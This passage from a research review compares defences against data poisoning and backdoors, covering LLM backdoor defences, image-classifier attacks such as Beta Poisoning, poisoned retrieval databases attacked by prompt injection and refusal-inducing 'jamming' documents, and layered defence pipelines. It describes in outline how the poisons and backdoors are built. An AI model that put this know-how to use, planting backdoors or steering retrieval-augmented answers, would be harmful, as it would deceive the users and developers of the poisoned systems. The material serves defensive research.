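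The choice of test attacks can hide a much larger failure. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tried four published defences for language models against backdoors with changed labels and clean-label ones. They used the same three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a phrase and a writing style) in both cases. These are average attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over three datasets:

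| Defence | Changed labels | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 95% |
| BEEAR | 17% | 90% |
| CROW | 16% | 91% |
| RepGuard | 92% | 31% |
| DeCE | 60% | 63% |

BEEAR and CROW failed on clean-label attacks, but researchers who tested them only on attacks with changed labels could have reported success against three kinds of trigger and on three datasets. RepGuard had the opposite weakness, to attacks with changed labels. Testing more triggers may therefore not reveal a gap in coverage if the poisons are all labelled the same way.

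Researchers can also underestimate an attack by carelessly choosing which training examples to poison. Many choose them at random or by a simple rule. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studies backdoors in fine-tuned language models, treats the choice as an optimisation problem and warns that tests without this step can drastically underestimate a model's vulnerability. The search took about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark, an amount of computing that a determined attacker could probably obtain.

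Testing has become somewhat broader since the 2025 review. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tests a defence on ten attacks, four of them clean-label, and adds experiments on ImageNet-1K and vision transformers. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) tests another defence on six attacks and includes an adaptive one, but BadNets and Blended are still among the six, and the usual poisoning rate is 10%. Both papers cover only backdoor attacks.

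### What the reviews leave out

The review by Abad and colleagues does not cover indiscriminate or targeted poisoning. A defence could therefore satisfy all the review's recommendations without being tested against an attack that lacks a trigger. The experiments use only images, and the literature search covers nine conferences and no journals.

Cinà and colleagues include all three goals, but their grid dates from 2022 and also concentrates on images. Later work has not updated it. Xu and colleagues, Tajalli and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues all study backdoors. Schwarzschild and colleagues add targeted attacks but leave out indiscriminate attacks, which lower overall accuracy. No source here counts which datasets, poisoning rates and adaptive attackers researchers have used for indiscriminate attacks, as the 2025 review does for other attacks.

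Neither review recorded whether a defence had been tested against several attacks in the same training set. A defence could therefore have a paper in every relevant cell of the 2022 grid and still fail when two of those attacks occur together, as TraceGuard did when BadCLIP++ was combined with a simple patch.

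## Whether simple and optimised attacks need separate defences

A developer rarely knows in advance whether an attacker will use a simple method, such as pasting stickers on photographs, or an optimised one, such as spending hours computing faint changes to them. A common view is that simple attacks and complex, data-intensive ones need separate defences, but nobody appears to have tested this directly, so the claim is an inference from experiments with other aims. In their overview, Cinà and colleagues draw a similar contrast between heuristic attacks, which have limited success against suitable defences, and stealthier, more effective attacks, which require optimisation that takes a lot of computation.

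### The case for separate defences

The argument has four premises:

1. Simple attacks leave marks in the data, such as a repeated pattern or a wrong label.
2. Optimised attacks may leave no such marks and show up only in a network's features or gradients.
3. Attacks that alter most of the training set remove the clean majority on which filtering and voting rely.
4. Settings strong enough for the hardest attacks cost too much accuracy when the attack is easy to stop.

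If all four hold, no single defence with a single setting suits every case.

Many results fit the idea that simple and optimised attacks leave different traces. A nearest-neighbour check can detect wrong labels but not gradient matching, which leaves the labels correct. Adding faint noise to images disrupts gradient matching but doesn't hide a bright sticker. The distinction is not strict, though, because spectral signatures detected simple patch triggers in a network's features but failed on the raw pixels. Even a simple attack may therefore be easier to find in the features.

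Whether an attack changes labels can also matter more than whether it is optimised. The language-model defence BEEAR stopped most attacks that changed labels but hardly any clean-label ones, even though both used the same kinds of trigger.

The premise that most of the data is clean has the firmest basis. A filter needs a reference for what is normal, and a vote needs enough unaffected models to outvote the others. But this premise concerns the amount of poison, so it applies to both simple and optimised attacks.

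The loss of accuracy varies too much between defences to support a general rule. Against Bullseye Polytope, accuracy under the strongest setting of adversarial poisoning was less than three points lower than under the weakest, a loss that many developers would accept. DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points when training from scratch, which fewer would accept.

Even if simple and optimised attacks need separate defences, a defender can choose the right one only if they know which kind of attack they face. Otherwise they have to run both, with the overhead of each, so in practice they would be using a combined defence.

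### The case against

The argument against separate defences is that a poison has no effect unless it changes training, so a defence that detects or limits that change might work however the attacker made the poisons. Hong and colleagues took this approach with gradient shaping.

Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data comes closest to proving that one defence can handle both simple and optimised attacks. Its certificate applies equally to sticker and gradient-matching poisons, but on CIFAR-10 the median guarantee covered only nine poisons. TraceGuard supports the argument at larger scales. It found at least 90% of the poisons in 19 attack configurations with the same settings, but it missed most of the poisons from a simple patch attack when another attack was present.

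Even if every poison changes training, this defence may not be able to measure every change. Little is Enough, the attack that Bouaziz and colleagues adapted, keeps its gradients within the normal spread of clean ones. Koh and colleagues got past five outlier filters by placing poisons close together, even though those poisons did great damage.

A defence against the strongest attack cannot be assumed to cover weaker ones, because which attack is strongest depends on the dataset and on how the victim trains. Geiping and colleagues saw protection against one attack carry over to others, but only for faint, computed changes, and strengthening their simulated patch attack made the defence worse.

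Cinà and colleagues report that backdoors built with methods inspired by the two-level problem are better at countering existing defences. That is a good reason to include them in tests, but a defence that passes may still fail against a simple trigger such as a pasted sticker.

### Separating optimisation from the amount of data

The phrase "complex, data-intensive attacks" combines two properties that can occur separately:

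| How the attacker makes the poisons | Small share of the training set | Large share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A sticker on 1% of the photographs | Random label flipping, or simple synthetic patterns on nearly every photograph |
| Optimisation | Gradient matching on 1% of the photographs | Computed faint changes to nearly every photograph |

The synthetic patterns come from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, 2021), which examines why faint changes to a whole dataset can ruin a model. The changes are almost linearly separable, which means that a linear classifier given only the changes, without the photographs, could identify the class of each one almost perfectly. A network trained on the altered photographs can learn to rely on the changes as a shortcut instead of learning what dogs and parrots look like. The shortcut is useless on ordinary photographs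 because they lack the changes.

Yu then generated linearly separable patterns directly and found them as powerful as carefully computed changes. Preparing ImageNet took dozens of hours with earlier attacks and several seconds with Yu's method. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on this by computing the changes with only linear classifiers. An attacker can therefore need control of nearly all the training data but very little computation.

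If simple and optimised attacks both work through a shortcut, a defence that disrupts the shortcut might stop both. There would then be no need for two defences that differ only in whether they are designed for optimised attacks. A defence that relies on most of the training data being clean could still fail against both kinds of attack.

Waheed and colleagues used the same simple text trigger in all their tests of DP-SGD. They overcame the defence without any optimisation by raising the number of poisons from 67 to 3,367.

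Whether an attack is optimised can also affect how well a defence works. In Hong and colleagues' tests on one linear classifier, clipping gradients helped against random label flipping but not against an optimised attack with the same poisoning rate.

A direct test of the separate-defences claim would vary both properties while keeping the attacker's goal, the labels and the model the same. It would compare one general defence, with fixed settings, against a pair of specialised defences. The defender would not know which attack was present. Both options would have to reduce clean accuracy by the same amount, because otherwise the pair could do better simply by discarding more data.

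### Four defences against Beta Poisoning

Beta Poisoning is a cheap indiscriminate attack on linear classifiers, introduced by Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*. Suppose the attacker holds n photographs of dogs, x₁ to x_n. They look for a new image x that maximises

P(x | dog) = (1/n) · Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / h)

where h is the average distance between pairs of those photographs. The result is an image in the most crowded part of the dog class, which the attacker labels "parrot". To save time, they build each poison as a weighted mixture of 15 to 30 dog photographs and adjust only the weights. This still involves some optimisation, but the attacker doesn't have to train a model or see the victim's training data.

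In one test on CIFAR-10, Beta Poisoning made 75 poisons in about 9 seconds, while an attack that tackled the two-level optimisation problem took 4 hours 41 minutes. Beta Poisoning did comparable or greater damage. In a two-dimensional illustration, the slower attack favoured a location far from the crowded centre that Beta Poisoning uses. A filter that looked for isolated points and ignored labels might therefore catch the slower attack's poison more easily.

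Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü (2022), in *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models*, found beta poisoning ineffective against neural networks. They also built a defence that identified poisoned samples with 99% accuracy on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10.

Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, designed four more defences. They noticed that the poisons lie very close to one another and near the average of the class they imitate. In the example, each defence looks for a different sign of this:

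- **Proximity** flags an example if its nearest neighbours are unusually close.
- **Neighbourhood comparison** flags an example if most of its nearest neighbours have one label but most examples in a neighbourhood twice as large have the other.
- **Clustering** groups the images labelled "parrot" by their distance from the average dog and flags the closest group.
- **Mean distance** flags any image labelled "parrot" that lies within a set distance of the average dog.

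The tests used two classes at a time and a poisoning rate of 20%:

| Defence | Poisons found, MNIST | Flagged examples that were poisons, MNIST | Poisons found, CIFAR-10 | Flagged examples that were poisons, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 100% | 54.5% | 98% | 61.9% |
| Clustering | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Mean distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

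On MNIST, neighbourhood comparison discarded about a fifth of the clean images. The perfect scores are a best case, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose each defence's settings to maximise its accuracy at identifying these poisons. The proximity defence missed poisons when its distance threshold was below 3 and flagged too many clean images when it was above 5. A real defender would not know which images were poisoned, so they could not find that range in the same way.

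Gulciftci and Gursoy compared their four Beta Poisoning defences only with one another, so how they compare with general defences is unknown. They justify the new defences by saying that existing ones don't specialise in Beta Poisoning, but this doesn't show that the existing ones fail against it. A general filter might work well here. The sphere filter removes a point labelled "parrot" if it lies far from the average parrot, while the mean distance defence removes it if it lies close to the average dog. Gulciftci and Gursoy prefer to measure distance from the average dog because the poisons, which are labelled as parrots, distort the parrot average. Steinhardt and colleagues had already found the same weakness in filters that estimate class centres from poisoned data.

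The proximity defence removes crowded examples, whereas an ordinary outlier filter removes isolated ones, so a developer who used both would discard examples at both extremes. The proximity defence could remove a lot of data from clean datasets with many near-identical photographs, and Gulciftci and Gursoy expect it to struggle when examples are densely packed. They left tests against other attacks, including adaptive ones, and combinations with other defences to future work.

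### Poisoned retrieval databases

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives documents from a database along with the user's question. A program called a retriever turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, then selects the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. An attacker who adds documents to the database can influence the model's answers without changing its weights.

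Poisoning a retrieval database differs from poisoning training data. A poisoned document affects an answer only if the retriever selects it, and deleting it from the database removes its influence. A defender can also inspect the few documents behind an answer, and there are no training gradients to clip. Results from retrieval therefore suggest how defences behave in general but don't measure how well training defences work.

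*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences against 13 attacks. Targeted attacks made the system give a chosen wrong answer. Denial-of-service attacks made it refuse to answer, either for selected questions or whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The table gives attack success on Natural Questions, one of the benchmark's question sets. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG change how the system uses the retrieved documents. RobustRAG produces an answer from each of several separate groups of documents and combines the answers, much like voting across models. TrustRAG combines filtering with other changes to the system.

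| Attack | Goal | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, no access to the retriever | Wrong answer | 94% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 3% |
| Prompt injection, with access to the retriever | Wrong answer | 97% | 36% | 33% | 28% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | Wrong answer | 62% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | Wrong answer | 64% | 56% | 57% | 28% | 6% |
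| JamInject | Refusal | 85% | 7% | 8% | 53% | 1% |
| JamOracle | Refusal | 87% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| JamOpt | Refusal | 59% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped JamOracle almost completely but left all seven targeted attacks with success rates between 33% and 69%. This may be because a targeted poison supplies a plausible false fact, whereas a poison meant to cause a refusal gives the model no alternative to the answers in the other documents.

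This is evidence that the attacker's goal matters, but it is not much evidence about optimisation. Two pairs of rows in the table are more useful for that, because the attacks in each pair share a goal and a basic method, but only one can exploit the retriever's parameters. That access made little difference to any of the four defences. Among refusal attacks, RobustRAG did worse against JamInject, which simply injects an instruction, than against JamOpt, which optimises its text.

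TrustRAG is a counterexample to the claim that different attacks need different defences, at least on these questions, because it held the success rate of all 13 attacks to 6% or less. However, it lowered the share of correct answers from 99% to 82% against an attack called Phantom, which never succeeded even without a defence. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the whole benchmark that such combined defences do better than others but only partly solve the problem.

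Adding correct documents to the database also helped. CRAG-AK, one of the strongest targeted attacks, succeeded 88% of the time on the original database, 50% after a medium expansion and 20% after a large one. However, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean training text barely protected models against the backdoors they tested. Correct documents can displace poisoned ones because a retriever selects only a few, whereas a model in training learns from every example.

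### Combining defences

A defender who can't predict the attack may use several defences together. Each defence adds work, and some need an extra round of training. The defence called adversarial poisoning is slow even on its own.

False alarms also accumulate. If filters discard shares f₁, f₂ and so on of the clean data, and their mistakes are independent, the total share lost is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

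Five filters that each discard 5% of the photographs would together discard about 23% if their mistakes were independent. The filters would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the total would be smaller but the loss would be concentrated on rare kinds of photograph.

The poisons that different filters miss also overlap. If two filters each missed 10% of 500 poisons, five would remain if their mistakes were independent and 50 if they missed the same ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 40 well-chosen gradient-matching poisons were enough for an attack.

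Layered defences can help or hinder one another. A filter that removed 98% of Waheed and colleagues' 3,367 poisons would leave about 67, a number that DP-SGD handled well. This combination looks promising in theory, although the surviving poisons might be the most effective ones. Two filters may combine less well, because if the first removes most of the poisons, a second that uses spectral signatures needs a wider gap between poisoned and clean examples to be sure of separating the rest.

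The strongest case for testing combinations comes from a master's thesis from November 2026, He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The system answered questions about UK building regulations, using text passages and an automatically built graph of facts. The thesis tested three layers of defence:

- A retrieval filter favoured passages from an approved list of documents.
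- A graph check removed links that contradicted a table of trusted values.
- A generation check withheld an answer unless its cited evidence supported it.

The experiment covered all eight combinations, including no defence. The attack added passages designed to corrupt the graph, aimed at 72 questions, and the system answered each question three times:

| Layers in use | Attack success | Refusals | Correct answers |
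|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Retrieval | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Retrieval and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| Retrieval and generation | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| Graph and generation | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

The full defence tied for the lowest attack success rate, but it answered fewer questions correctly than the undefended system because it refused most of them. The combinations with the generation check lost 58 to 74 percentage points of accuracy on questions that the attacker had not targeted.

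Testing the layers separately would not have predicted how they performed together. Used alone, the retrieval filter raised the share of correct answers by 43.5 points, and the generation check lowered it by 37.5. Adding both effects to the undefended 42.1% predicts about 48%, but the actual figure was 19.4%. The retrieval filter added only 14.8 points when combined with the generation check, which still withheld answers that would have been correct.

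The retrieval filter, the best of the layers, kept every poisoned passage out of the model's prompt, but a few attacks still succeeded. The system had already copied false claims from the poisoned documents into its graph descriptions, which none of the layers inspected. He's thesis recommends controlling which documents enter the system before it builds the graph.

The thesis argues that testing every combination takes little more work than testing one layer at a time. That is reasonable for three layers in a retrieval system, where nobody has to retrain the model. Six training defences would give 64 combinations, and the tester would need to train models for each combination and each attack. They might have to test only the combinations they would seriously consider using. The thesis also tested its eight configurations against only one kind of attack, so we can't tell from the results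 whether the layers would complement one another against a mixture.

### An example pipeline

Suppose a company collects 50,000 photographs in ten classes from the public web and trains a classifier from scratch. It uses four layers:

1. A nearest-neighbour label check, with features from a network trained on trusted data.
2. Spectral signatures, set to discard 15% of the remaining photographs.
3. Friendly Noise, which adds faint noise to the photographs during training.
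4. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a trigger in the finished model.

If the data are clean and the label check discards 0.6% of them, as in Peri and colleagues' test, the two filters leave about 42,200 photographs. The image noise would probably reduce accuracy further, as it did in most of the separate tests.

Nobody has tested this pipeline as a whole. The table gives rough expectations based on separate tests and on how each method works:

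| Attack | Label check | Spectral signatures | Image noise | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sticker trigger, changed labels | Likely to help | Likely to help | Unlikely | Likely to help |
| One sticker trigger, correct labels | Unlikely | Uncertain | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| Random label flipping | Likely to help | Uncertain | Unlikely | Cannot help |
| Gradient matching | Unlikely | May help | Likely to help | Cannot help |
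| Several backdoors at once | Helps if labels are wrong | May miss some | Helps if triggers are faint | May miss all |
| Faint changes to nearly every photograph | Unlikely | Unlikely | Uncertain | Cannot help |

The company depends mainly on one or two of its four layers of defence against most of these attacks. Three defences are useful against the crude sticker attack, but there may be none against a sticker on correctly labelled photographs. Replacing image noise with DP-SGD might help when a clean-label backdoor uses few poisoned images, but it could reduce accuracy much more than image noise does, and the protection could disappear as the number of poisoned images grows.

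Ordinary security measures could close some gaps even when defenders can't predict the kind of attack. Cinà and colleagues recommend limiting who can change training data, monitoring the system and keeping records that let investigators trace poisoned data to its source. They also suggest collecting data at varied times and places. These measures are harder to apply to photographs from strangers' websites, because the company collecting them controls neither the files nor who uploads them.

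The company's defences would still be weakest against attacks that faintly alter nearly every photograph. The company could detect the damage by testing the model on a small set of photographs taken by its own staff. It would then need a different source of data, since removing the altered photographs would leave almost nothing to train on.
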